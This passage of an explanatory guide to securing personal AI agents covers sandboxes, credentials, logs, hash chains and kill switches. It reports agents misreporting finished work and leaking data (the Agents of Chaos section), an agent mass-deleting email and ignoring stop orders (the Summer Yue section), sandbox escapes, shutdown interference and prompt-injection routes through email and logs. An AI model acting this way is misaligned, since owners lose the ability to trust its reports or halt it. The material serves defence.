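This problem is harder for a personal agent, because its owner uses the same large services as everyone else. If the photographer allows Google Drive so the agent can reach her spreadsheet, the same addresses also lead to the thief's Drive. Dots leave more of these access decisions to the owner. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), they can ask before opening each new website. OpenAI advises against the setting that always allows new sites, but asking each time means another approval prompt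 for every new site.

### Isolating the agent's programs

These limits also have to hold against the agent itself. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

The strength of the barrier depends partly on how much the agent's programs share with the rest of the computer. A container gives a program its own view of the files but normally shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a hostile program would also have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines use some extra memory and start more slowly.

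This layer would help the photographer most if she installed a malicious skill. If the skill ran a password-stealing program inside a virtual machine, the program would find only what was in that machine, not the passwords saved in her laptop's browser.

Perplexity runs each task for Computer, its cloud agent, in a small virtual machine based on Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon. Dotson (2026), in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful*, describes the sandbox, called SPACE, which the company introduced in July. Perplexity says it first evaluated existing sandboxes and found that many of them isolated programs well but left passwords and keys exposed, while others suited short jobs but not sessions lasting hours or days.

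SPACE can pause a session, resume it later or branch it into several sandboxes. Pausing is useful for an agent that has to wait three days for a client's reply, but an instruction planted in the agent's files or memory could also survive the pause.

OpenAI gives each Dot its own cloud computer, which its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as a protected workspace. By contrast, all of an owner's Grok Bots share one cloud computer, including its files, signed-in websites and command-line credentials, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. This makes it easy for one Bot to continue another's work. But if the photographer had one Bot reading strangers' mail and another doing her banking, a hijacked mail Bot could use any bank session the banking Bot had left open. xAI warns owners not to put anything on the computer that one of their Bots shouldn't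 be able to use.

Anthropic gave up some of Cowork's isolation to make it more reliable. At first, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could authorize an exception. But Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only the code that Claude executes in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the file and network limits still apply to that code. Connectors that run on the user's computer also moved outside, which people who think of Cowork as fully isolated may not expect. Anthropic now treats these connectors like any other software the user chooses to install.

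Isolation can also prevent security teams from monitoring an agent. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine. To address this, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event records afterwards.

Anthropic says the established isolation software has been dependable across its products, but its own network check failed. This suggests some caution about newer systems such as SPACE, where Perplexity has built its own software around Firecracker. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them, and he praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

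OpenClaw's owners can turn on its sandbox by changing a couple of lines in the settings, according to Auth0, a company that sells login software. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* recommends also replacing the agent's general access to the command line with narrow, pre-approved commands. A command that can only save an invoice can't install a program, even if an email has misled the model.

### Passwords the model never sees

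If a credential is inside the sandbox, anyone who takes control of the agent can use it and perhaps copy it. Akamai points out that an injected command could steal the file in which OpenClaw kept its keys. A safer design keeps credentials in a separate service. When the agent requests new invoices, the service adds the credential, forwards the request to the mail provider and returns only the mail, so the model never receives the credential and can't reveal it.

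OpenAI's developer toolkit separates the harness from the machine that runs the model's code, and AI News reports that this keeps credentials off that machine. Password managers have begun to offer something similar to ordinary users. *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers one such service from October.

Since 2 December, Dots has also been able to sign in to some websites with the owner's saved passwords. With 1Password, the owner selects the login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in. OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password. If that is true, it should prevent the kind of attack in which Comet's agent opened an unlocked vault and read out a password.

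The account has less protection than the password. Xcelcor points out that after the owner approves a login, the Dot stays signed in until the session expires. An injection that arrives the next day could use the account without the password. OpenAI does require the owner to take over for money transfers and password changes. These protections don't cover a password that the owner pastes into the chat.

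Many services can issue an access token that allows less than the owner's password does. For example, a token might let the agent read mail but not send it, or stop working after an hour. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. A thief who stole a token like this from the photographer's agent couldn't use it to change her password and lock her out.

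She could limit her losses further by giving the agent a payment card that the bank caps at $150 a week. The harness can apply the same cap, but the bank's cap still works if an attacker takes over the harness. If she checks her statement every four weeks, the most she can lose between checks is

4 × $150 = $600.

She can work this out without knowing how often prompt injection succeeds. By contrast, a reviewer that catches 90% of bad payments does not limit how large a missed payment can be.

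### An account for the agent

Most personal agents use their owner's accounts, so a mail or file service gives both the same permissions and records their actions in one history. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw and the Growing Security Risks of Agentic AI* warns that a compromised agent often stays within its permissions, which makes the misuse hard to tell from normal activity.

Agent identity means giving the agent its own account, with separate credentials and permissions. The photographer could create a new email address for invoices and share only her accounts folder and one spreadsheet with it. An injection couldn't leak years of correspondence with clients, because the agent couldn't access it. The spreadsheet's edit history would show whether she or the agent had changed a figure. She could also close the agent's account without locking herself out of her own.

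The arrangement is less convenient. The agent would miss any bill that a supplier sent to her old address. Forwarding all her mail to the agent would remove much of the protection. Some services, perhaps including her bank, may not offer a second login with fewer rights.

Employers can set this up more easily because they already manage accounts for their staff. Riley reports that OpenAI has previewed specialist agents, each with its own identity and credentials for one defined job. OpenAI tested them internally on jobs that included procurement and invoice processing.

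OpenAI's existing workspace agents use different identities depending on where they run. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent running in ChatGPT can use the app connections of the person it is working for. In Slack, it generally uses a shared connection or its own, because Slack can't pause the run while each person logs in. An employee could then use the agent to get information that their own account can't access. An agent with its own account can therefore need tighter limits than the people who use it, especially if their access differs.

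In November 2026, OpenAI described how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally. It combines the Codex sandbox and automatic review with agent identity, monitoring and trusted control-plane services, which start and manage other programs. Keeping these services separate from an agent makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own restrictions if it is hijacked.

Anthropic is less certain about whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mix of the two. The photographer's agent would probably need a mix too, with its own email address for invoices and limited access to her main inbox for new enquiries.

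### Access that the job requires

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that its owner meant it to have. Suppose two of the photographer's clients are named Anna, and the agent sends one of them the other's contract. The sandbox would allow the email because the mail service is on the allowlist, the token permits sending, and the contract is in a folder the agent needs. An attacker could cause the same email deliberately through prompt injection. The agent could also pay a false invoice for $45, which is within the limit on her card.

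She could narrow the agent's access again, for instance by letting it draft emails but not send them. That would prevent the mix-up if she read the drafts carefully. She could also let it reply only to people who have written to her first, but this wouldn't stop the thief, because he has just written to her. If she wants the agent to send email on its own, a person or another model has to check the content, and both make mistakes.

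The company behind an online connector can change what the connector does after the owner has approved it, whereas software on her own computer stays the same until somebody updates it. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar connectors on fake data first. In its guidance on assigning tasks to Cowork remotely, Anthropic advises users to connect an agent only if they are comfortable with everything it could do, including things they don't intend.

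### A Mac mini or a cloud machine

An owner who wants to keep an agent off her everyday computer can buy a second one, such as a Mac mini, or run the agent on a machine in its maker's cloud.

The Mac mini separates the agent from the files on the photographer's laptop. A bad command could ruin the Mac mini but not the picture archive. But she could easily undo this separation by accident if she signs in with her usual Apple account, which may sync her documents and saved passwords to the new machine. The Mac mini may also be able to reach her backup drive over her home network.

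She would have to trust the harness's developers and, to a large extent, herself, because she would be responsible for installing updates, turning on the sandbox and keeping the control page off the public internet. She would also have to trust a model provider with the text of her mail, unless she ran the model on the Mac mini too.

Running the agent on a cloud machine keeps it away from everything in the owner's home except what she connects. But the agent's maker then handles her mail, files and signed-in sessions, so she has to trust the company's staff and its separation of one customer from another. A mistake by the company could expose many owners at once, but it employs people to prevent such mistakes, and she probably doesn't.

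Anthropic argues that how strongly an agent is isolated should depend on how well the user can supervise it. By that standard, the photographer is probably better off with the cloud machine, since she isn't a system administrator and her mail and money are online either way. A Mac mini makes more sense for someone who has confidential files, can run a good enough model locally and doesn't mind maintaining a server.

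## Activity logs

In the morning, the photographer will want to know what the agent did overnight. She can ask the agent for a summary, or open the harness's list of tool calls, which includes the details and result of each one. She can also check what outside services recorded, for example in her sent mail, her spreadsheet's edit history and her bank statement. All of these are called logs, but they come from different sources, and their records of the same night can differ.

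### One payment, recorded three times

Suppose the agent pays a bill from the print lab at 3:12 a.m. A good entry in the harness's list might look like this invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 03:12:08 |
| Trigger | New email from the print lab, 03:11:40 |
| Material read | The email; the attached invoice, no. 2071; her list of past payments |
| Action | Pay $42.00 to the print lab, account ending 4410 (source of number: past payments) |
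| Approval | No prompt; her rule allows bills under $50 from companies she has paid before |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference 88213 |

The agent would probably summarize its work in one sentence, such as "I paid the print lab." That is easier to read than the tool calls, but the model generates the summary like any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches those calls. If a stranger's email had misled the model about whose account it was paying, the summary would probably contain the same mistake.

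The harness fills in its list from the calls it ran, so the model can't omit one or describe it too favourably. But for anything that happens outside the harness, the list relies on the results that services send back, and "accepted" doesn't mean that the money arrived. The bank's record shows where the money went, but it doesn't include the email that started the payment and usually doesn't show that an agent made it.

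Most of the detail in the table matters only when something has gone wrong. If the agent had paid a thief's fake invoice for $45, nearly every line would look the same. She could detect the fraud from the account number and the note that it came from that night's email, not from past payments. Without that note, the log would show an ordinary-looking payment to the print lab.

The log should also cover what the agent read on nights when it did nothing else. An idle Dot, for instance, still reads its owner's apps, which OpenAI calls proactive research (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). A record of actions alone would be blank for those hours, even though an injection could enter the agent's memory then. If the owner later finds a false note about a supplier in that memory, the list of material read offers the best chance of tracing it to an email.

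### Agents that reported work they hadn't done

The best evidence that an agent's summary can be wrong comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which describes the experiment that OpenClaw's creator complained about. Each of the six OpenClaw agents ran around the clock on its own virtual machine in the cloud. The agents had Proton email accounts and could run commands, keep files and memories, and talk to people on Discord. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over the two weeks, the twenty researchers documented eleven cases in which something went wrong. In several, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

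One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept asking, it offered to reset the email account, checked that she meant it, and went ahead. Ash then reported that the secret was gone. Chris opened the mailbox on Proton's website and found the email still there. The reset had wiped only the email setup on Ash's machine, so the agent had lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand.

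A list of tool calls would have accurately shown commands that removed local files and no request to Proton to delete a message. But a reader would have had to know the difference, and a busy owner might well have seen "reset" and moved on. Checking the mailbox settled the question in a few seconds. For anything important, the photographer should likewise check the service where the result is supposed to be.

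The false account then spread. The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long description on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, presenting the episode as proof that Ash would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". It posted and removed several versions. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having accessed and deleted Natalie's password without authorisation. Two records now described the password as deleted, but the other agent had presumably got its information from Ash, so the second record was not independent evidence.

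Summaries can also leave things out. A researcher who was not the owner asked another agent, Jarvis, to list all the emails from a 12-hour window. Jarvis listed six, then gave the complete list of 18 when he asked it to cross-check. It should not have given a stranger either list, but the missing emails are more worrying for an owner, who could ask what came in overnight, get a similarly incomplete answer and have no reason to ask again.

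Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their cases don't measure how often they do. Steinberger objected to the broad permissions, which explain how Ash could wipe its email setup but not why it misreported the result, so his objection matters less for this finding than for the others.

The agents' scheduled tasks often failed to start during the study, until an upgrade fixed part of the problem. A task that never starts makes no tool calls, so if the photographer's nightly check for bills fails to run, the log is empty, just as it would be after a night with no bills. The harness can make the difference clear by also recording every time it wakes the agent, even when there is nothing to do.

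### An attacker's own notes

An agent's records of itself can also be evidence after an attack. In autumn 2026, an attacker's agent spent about two weeks trying to extract cloud credentials from Perplexity. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Perplexity's staff found the attacker's server during the attack, with more than 10,000 files that anyone could browse. The attacker was using Cairn, an open-source security testing program that stores what its agents learn as "facts" and uses them to assign further work.

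Perplexity learned from these files that the agent had got into two other companies, and warned both. But a "fact" in such a file is only something that a model concluded. Perplexity counted 37 conclusions in which the agent had marked a line of attack as a dead end, and later tasks returned to 19 of them to try something new. An agent that reports success too readily, as Ash did, could just as easily list access that it never had, and an investigator who believed it would announce a breach that hadn't happened.

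Perplexity had better evidence about its own systems. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services, recorded 3,681 failed attempts to look up files over 14 hours, using more than 3,300 different names. The attacker's agent was guessing the names of files that might hold secrets, and it opened no private file. The log is better evidence than the agent's notes mainly because the agent had no part in writing it.

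### What the products show their owners

Perplexity promises the most for Personal Computer. According to Cult of Mac's *Perplexity wants Mac mini to be your AI project manager [Now available]*, every session produces a full audit trail, and MacRumors says users can watch the agent's actions as they happen and reverse them later. Neither article says how long Perplexity keeps the trail. Cult of Mac also complains that the company offered limited transparency about how it handles data.

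*Perplexity Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, is less favorable. It says that the company logs activity at the level of its cloud infrastructure, but that anyone who relies on the default records can't see individual tool calls or browsing steps. It also found no documentation of a feature that flags unusual sessions or sends agents' actions to companies' security log systems. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a feature can exist without documentation, and an audit trail that is enough for a home user may have too little detail for a security team. The photographer could test the audit trail by checking whether its record of one payment includes the account number.

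Google's Gemini, which can operate apps on an Android phone, has a much more limited log. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes a "View progress" button that lets the owner watch Gemini work. If she switches to something else, a notification that she can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen until Gemini finishes. Google said it would soon add a history to the phone's privacy dashboard, showing which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used.

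That would show her that Gemini had opened her banking app but not what it paid. The 24 hours are also short, so if she looked once a week, she would see only one day in seven. Google's choice makes some sense for a phone assistant that starts automating an app only when the owner tells it to, since she already knows roughly what it was doing. It would be much less suitable for an agent that works through the night. Google also promises that outside experts will audit key parts of its security code. Such an audit can confirm that the software handles data as Google describes, but it doesn't give the owner a record of what her agent did on a given day.

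OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that owners of Dots can review the agent's work, give feedback and change its direction as it goes. If the task was a presentation, the owner can usefully review the finished work, but it wouldn't show an email that the Dot sent along the way. She would have to look for that in her sent folder. ChatGPT users can also request a copy of their data, which OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says may take up to seven days to arrive. That is fast enough for a dispute with a supplier but far too slow to stop a theft. Before relying on the export, an owner should check that it includes the Dot's tool calls as well as her conversations with it.

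OpenClaw gives its owner the most control, because the records are on her own machine. She can copy them, search them, keep them for years or delete them. The agent has much the same control. OpenClaw's memory includes a daily log that is meant to be append-only, with new lines added at the end and old ones left unchanged, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can modify all of the memory files. The daily log is also closer to a summary than to a list of tool calls. Before the harness condenses a conversation that has grown too long, it prompts the model to save whatever the model judges important. The session transcripts, which version 2.0 moved into a local database, are better evidence than the daily log.

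Companies can make export and deletion simple. Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* explains how users of its office assistant can download their history as a file that opens in any spreadsheet program, or delete all of it. A spreadsheet would let the photographer sort the entries by amount and compare them with her bank statement.

### Hash chains

A log is poor evidence if the agent, or an attacker who controls the agent, can edit it unnoticed. Locking the file helps, but not against someone with administrator rights. The usual addition is a hash chain, which makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

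A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the harness calculates a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

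h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, the two bars mean joining the two pieces end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and all earlier ones.

Suppose entry 41 records a $45 payment to a thief's account, and the log has 60 entries by midnight. The thief controls the computer and changes the account number in entry 41 to the print lab's. Anyone who recalculates h_41 will now get a different value from the one in the log. The thief can replace h_41 with the new value, but h_42 was calculated from the old one, so he has to replace that too, and so on up to h_60. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. The log is then consistent again, so a hash chain kept entirely on the agent's own machine offers little protection.

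The chain becomes useful when the harness sends a later hash somewhere the thief can't reach. If it sent the 64-character hash h_60 to the photographer's phone at midnight, and the thief edits entry 41 or any other of the 60 entries the next day, his recalculated h_60 won't match hers. To make it match, he would need to find a false entry that leads to the same hash, which would take far more attempts than all the world's computers could make.

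A mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not where. If she had also kept h_40 and h_50, and only h_40 still matched, she would know that the first change was in entries 41 to 50. To recover the original text, she would need a copy of the entries. The midnight hash does not protect entries written after midnight. A thief who makes a payment at 3:12 and edits the log at 3:15 escapes detection unless the harness sent out another hash in those three minutes. The harness can close most of that gap by sending each entry to a separate server as soon as it writes it, which also keeps a copy.

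A hash chain can't reveal an action that the harness never logged. Suppose a second payment went out just after entry 41 and never reached the log. The harness would calculate the next hash from h_41 and whatever it logged next, and every check would succeed because the missing payment was never an input to any hash. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because the next one logged becomes number 42. However, deleting an entry that a stored hash already covers would break the chain.

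Payments can go unlogged in fairly ordinary ways. The agent might write a small program that contacts the bank, and the harness may record only that the agent ran a program. Or a thief might copy the user's bank credential and pay himself from his own computer, where the user's harness isn't running. The user can catch both by comparing the log with her bank statement, because the bank keeps its own record of payments. If the statement lists twelve payments and the log lists eleven, one is missing from the log.

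A hash chain also preserves false entries. If Ash's false report that it had deleted the password had gone into a hash chain, later checks would have confirmed only that nobody had altered the report.

### Private data in the log

A detailed log of an inbox agent is nearly a second copy of the inbox. The fields that help the photographer trace a false invoice also contain her clients' names, her suppliers' account numbers and perhaps whole emails. The maker of a cloud agent holds this copy. Trail of Bits found that Perplexity's servers host the agent sessions of its Comet browser, while the user's browsing profile stays on the local machine. Personal Computer relies on those servers too, so erasing the Mac mini probably wouldn't erase the record of what the agent had done there. Xcelcor advises owners of Dots to check what the agent remembers and whether OpenAI uses its work to train models.

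Attackers can also find passwords in old records. At one of the other companies in the Perplexity case, the attacker's agent found an access token in the edit history of a program's code. Someone had deleted the token from the code, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrative control of a customer's workspace. A log that incidentally records credentials creates the same risk for as long as the log exists.

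An agent can disclose the records it has access to. In a test with fictional data, an agent named Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but handed over the full email that contained the number, along with bank and medical details. After a stranger claimed to be in a hurry, another agent, Ash, gave him a file listing the sender and subject of 124 emails. An agent that can read its own log could presumably be talked into sharing that too, so the detailed log is safer where the agent can't read it.

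Keeping less is the simplest protection. The photographer probably needs to know for years that she paid the print lab $42, but she may need the text of the email for only a month or two. Deleting that text from a hash chain would break the chain, just as a forgery would. To let her delete it safely, the harness can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chained entry. The harness should also add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover short items by guessing. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in well under an hour.

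Encryption can limit what the maker sees while the log exists. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* previews such a system for customers who build their own software on its models. An automated safety check examines the content, which stays in encrypted storage that the customer controls. If the check finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. The design would also suit personal agents, because the maker could offer help with a suspicious payment without reading the invoice.

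### Hostile text in the log

A log of what the agent read contains text from strangers, including thieves. Suppose an email arrives at night with an injection in its subject line, and the model ignores it. In the morning the photographer asks the agent to check the log for anything unusual, and the harness gives the model the same subject line again. The injection may work this time if the agent that reads the log uses a weaker model than the one that handled the email, and it could do more damage if that agent has more access.

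Companies face this problem whenever they use agents to search their logs. Perplexity credits its agent, Computer, with noticing the attack in its application logs and reporting it to the security team. The attacker chose the file names and addresses that his agent requested. Logs normally record such requests, so he could have put instructions for a log-reading agent in those names and addresses.

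Anthropic's automatic reviewer avoids a similar risk by not looking at the web pages and files the agent has read. A log can follow the same principle if the harness stores outside text separately. The photographer can then open that text, but an agent searching the log sees only fields such as the time, tool and amount. An agent that reads the full log should have no tools, so that an injection can't make it send or change anything. The injection could still make it leave the thief's payment out of its report, so the harness should notify the photographer of payments and new payees directly, with no model in between.

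### Logs that nobody reads in time

Cult of Mac objects that the audit trail and the kill switch leave the owner responsible for staying vigilant. The complaint is fair, because people click through approval prompts and are even less likely to read a log that never interrupts them. If the photographer's agent does 20 tasks a day with five tool calls each, the log grows by 700 entries a week. At five seconds per entry, reading them all would take her almost an hour. If one of those entries were a bad payment and she read 20 at random, she would have a 3% chance of finding it.

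A user can check an agent's log much more effectively by choosing what to read. A list of the week's payments might have four lines, which she could compare with her bank statement. But by then a thief may have had her money for six days. A log records a tool call as or after it runs, so on its own it can't prevent the first loss. It can help her prevent another, and it may help her get a refund or show a client which files leaked.

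Alerts make the log useful sooner. In the Perplexity attack, the agent's fastest sweep sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and the company traced the attacker's server before the attack ended. Other controls blocked the requests, but people learned of the attempt from the log. Activity on that scale is easy to notice, but an alert based on volume would miss a false invoice for $45, because it adds only one more small payment to several others. The photographer needs alerts for particular kinds of action, such as a payment to an account number she hasn't used before or an attachment sent to a new address. Ordinary code can check for both. She should keep the list short, or she will start dismissing alerts the way people dismiss approval prompts.

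The other reply is that the owner can undo the actions she finds in the log. Perplexity advertises Personal Computer's actions as reversible, and this is quite realistic for files if the harness saves the old version before each change. Saving old versions takes some storage and means keeping more private data. Sent emails and payments are much harder to reverse.

The harness could delay those actions. It could log the payment at 3:12, send the alert, and wait until noon to instruct the bank. The print lab wouldn't notice the difference, and the photographer would have the morning to cancel.

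## Kill switches

Stopping an agent is harder than cancelling a payment that hasn't gone out yet, because the agent may have several tasks running in different places by the time its user decides to stop it. A kill switch that halts one task can appear to have worked while the others continue.

### What has to stop

If a user gets an alert about a payment to a new account and wants the agent to stop everything, ending the current run may not be enough. The harness can end the run by sending the model no more text, which prevents the model from requesting another tool call. But a tool call that has already started may continue. For example, if the model has launched a program that deletes old messages one by one, the program no longer needs the model and will work through the whole inbox unless something ends it too. The harness could also start on any queued messages and tasks as soon as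 the run is over.

The agent may also have helpers. An OpenClaw agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, and these can start helpers of their own. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, each agent can have five active helpers by default, down to five levels, so the settings would in theory allow

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

helpers at once. An ordinary computer would give out long before that, but even with five helpers, a stop has to reach more than the agent she was talking to.

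If a user sends /stop in the chat where they assigned the job, OpenClaw ends the run, clears that conversation's queue and cancels the helpers, along with any helpers they started. It then reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it couldn't. This count is valuable because an unreported partial failure is worse than an obvious failure.

Typing /stop doesn't end commands that the agent deliberately started in the background. To end one of those, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells owners to ask the agent to kill the process, so the stop depends on the model again. OpenClaw also has a separate abort request for other programs to use. In its ordinary form, this request ends a conversation's run but leaves the helpers working. A stop button in a third-party app might therefore stop less than typing /stop would.

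A stop command may also leave timers running. OpenClaw's description of /stop covers work in progress and doesn't mention the heartbeat or scheduled jobs, so these presumably continue. If the photographer stops the agent at 3:20, the 3:30 heartbeat could wake it again, with the thief's email still in the inbox. ChatGPT lists scheduled tasks in a separate tab, where users can pause or delete each one, according to OpenAI's guide. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), from the workplace software company ServiceNow, describes a switch specifically for triggers. It detects triggers that keep firing on the same records, sends an alert, and can disable a trigger that passes a threshold. Its main purpose is to avoid paying for useless runs, but it would also catch an agent that kept waking up to repeat the same mistake.

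Even with all of this halted, the agent's credentials still work, and somebody else may have a copy.

### How Summer Yue lost her email

The best-known failure to stop a personal agent involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, so she was better prepared than most owners. She had tried the agent, OpenClaw, on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it through its work on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

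She then connected the agent to her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on the test inbox, but the real one was much larger, and she believes its size triggered compaction.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes, in a process called compaction. The model no longer receives anything the summary omits, however important. Yue's instruction was one sentence near the start of a conversation that later filled up with email, and she says the agent lost it during compaction. The request to clean up the inbox evidently survived in some form.

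Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete mail in bulk. The agent labelled one of them a "nuclear option", which would move everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, with a note to itself to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

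Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. Ying and colleagues write that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and that the director's lost instruction was not to delete any emails. Her posts don't quite support either claim by Ying and colleagues. The command in the screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list, and she had told the agent to wait for her decision. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

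Yue's own diagnosis, compaction, is plausible. It explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why three clear orders to stop had no effect, because she sent those while the agent was already deleting.

OpenClaw's next update suggests a reason. Version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw (2026) released in test form within days, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that the harness treats as a command to abort. It also made the harness accept a phrase with punctuation after it, and the release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as the example. The notes don't name Yue, but the resemblance to her messages is unlikely to be a coincidence. Before the update, the harness apparently treated at least two of those messages as ordinary conversation and left it to the model to act on them. The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders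 would now halt the run, regardless of how the model interpreted them.

The current version of OpenClaw passes an ordinary message to the model the next time it calls the model. If the agent is in the middle of a tool call that loops through a thousand emails, the message won't reach the model until the loop ends. The model's response then depends on both the message and a long record of a job that seems to be going well.

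The delay is expensive because agents work fast. Yue's posts don't give the speed of hers, but suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds and its owner needs five minutes to reach the machine. Five minutes is 300 seconds, so the agent takes

300 ÷ 2 = 150

actions before she gets there. If each action trashes a batch of 20 emails, that is 3,000 emails. A stop command that works from her phone within ten seconds would limit the agent to five actions, or 100 emails.

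### Stops that don't depend on the model

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Yue's agent could keep going without any such tendency, and a stop mechanism outside the model would have dealt with either problem. Enforcing her original instruction outside the model would also have worked, because compaction can't remove an approval rule that the harness enforces.

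OpenClaw's stop phrases now trigger a halt of this kind, but only if the wording matches. "Please stop" works, but a frightened owner is at least as likely to type "Please stop deleting my email", which isn't on the list and would go to the model. OpenClaw also has a setting that makes any new message abort the current run and start a fresh one. This is clumsy for everyday use, because a harmless afterthought such as "and use the blue folder" also interrupts the work. Some owners might accept that for an agent with access to an inbox or a bank account.

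The gateway also drops commands from senders who aren't on its list, according to AllThings.How, a site of technical guides. The site warns that people confuse /stop, which ends the agent's current session, with the command that stops the gateway process. Stopping the gateway does more than /stop, because OpenClaw's scheduler runs inside the gateway and can't start any jobs while it is down. But the owner generally has to do this at the computer or through a remote connection to it, and the photographer may not have access to either at 3:20 in the morning.

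Shutting down the computer halts everything running on it, including the background commands that /stop leaves alone. The scheduled jobs remain on the disk, however, and in the current version of OpenClaw, helpers interrupted by a restart can also resume by themselves once the gateway has confirmed that the owner's permission still holds. Helpers that she explicitly stopped stay stopped, so if she has time, she should send /stop before shutting down the machine. Otherwise, the agent may resume its work when she turns the computer back on.

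Resuming an agent's task after a restart is usually useful because it prevents a software update from ending a long task. But the harness then has to distinguish a deliberate stop by the owner from an incidental restart, and it can't do that from a loss of power alone.

Turning off the laptop doesn't stop a cloud agent. The owner can halt it only through whatever control the maker provides.

### Revoking credentials

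The last place to stop an agent is at the services it uses. If the photographer's mail provider no longer accepts the agent's token, the agent can't read or send her mail, wherever it is running and whatever state it is in. This also works against a thief who has copied the token to his own computer, where a stop in her harness would have no effect.

Revoking an agent's access can take several steps, even for professionals. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, offers a kill switch for AI agents that an administrator has to operate by hand, since suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger it. The administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Okta says these steps stop the agent from obtaining new tokens, but the agent keeps the ones it already has. Some services check with the issuer each time a token is used,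 while others accept it until it expires. If the agent received a one-hour token at 3:00 and the administrator finished all three steps at 3:20, a service that doesn't check would accept the token for another 40 minutes, enough for 1,200 actions at one every two seconds.

The photographer has no administrator and no single switch. She would have to remove the agent from the list of connected apps in each service's settings. Changing her password doesn't always cut off the agent, because some services let existing tokens and signed-in sessions continue. She would also have to remember which websites the agent has signed in to. Removing a saved login from her password manager prevents the next sign-in but doesn't end the current session, so she would need to use the website's option to sign out of all devices.

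She should probably freeze the payment card first, which many banks let customers do in their app. Her email comes next, because anyone who controls it can reset her other passwords. The shared folders can wait a few minutes. A list of these pages, written on the day she sets up the agent and kept somewhere the agent can't edit, would save her most of the searching.

All this makes revocation an inconvenient response to a false alarm. An owner can stop the agent with /stop in seconds and restart it just as quickly, but reconnecting half a dozen services might take her an hour. Knowing that, she will hesitate to revoke credentials, and it's reasonable to stop the run first and revoke them only if the log shows something worse than a simple mistake.

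### What a stop can't undo

Stopping an agent prevents its next action. It can't unsend an email or make a stolen tax return private again, and it doesn't by itself reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

Planted instructions also remain after a stop. A false note in the agent's memory will still be there when the photographer restarts the agent, so unless she finds and removes it first, the stop only postpones the problem.

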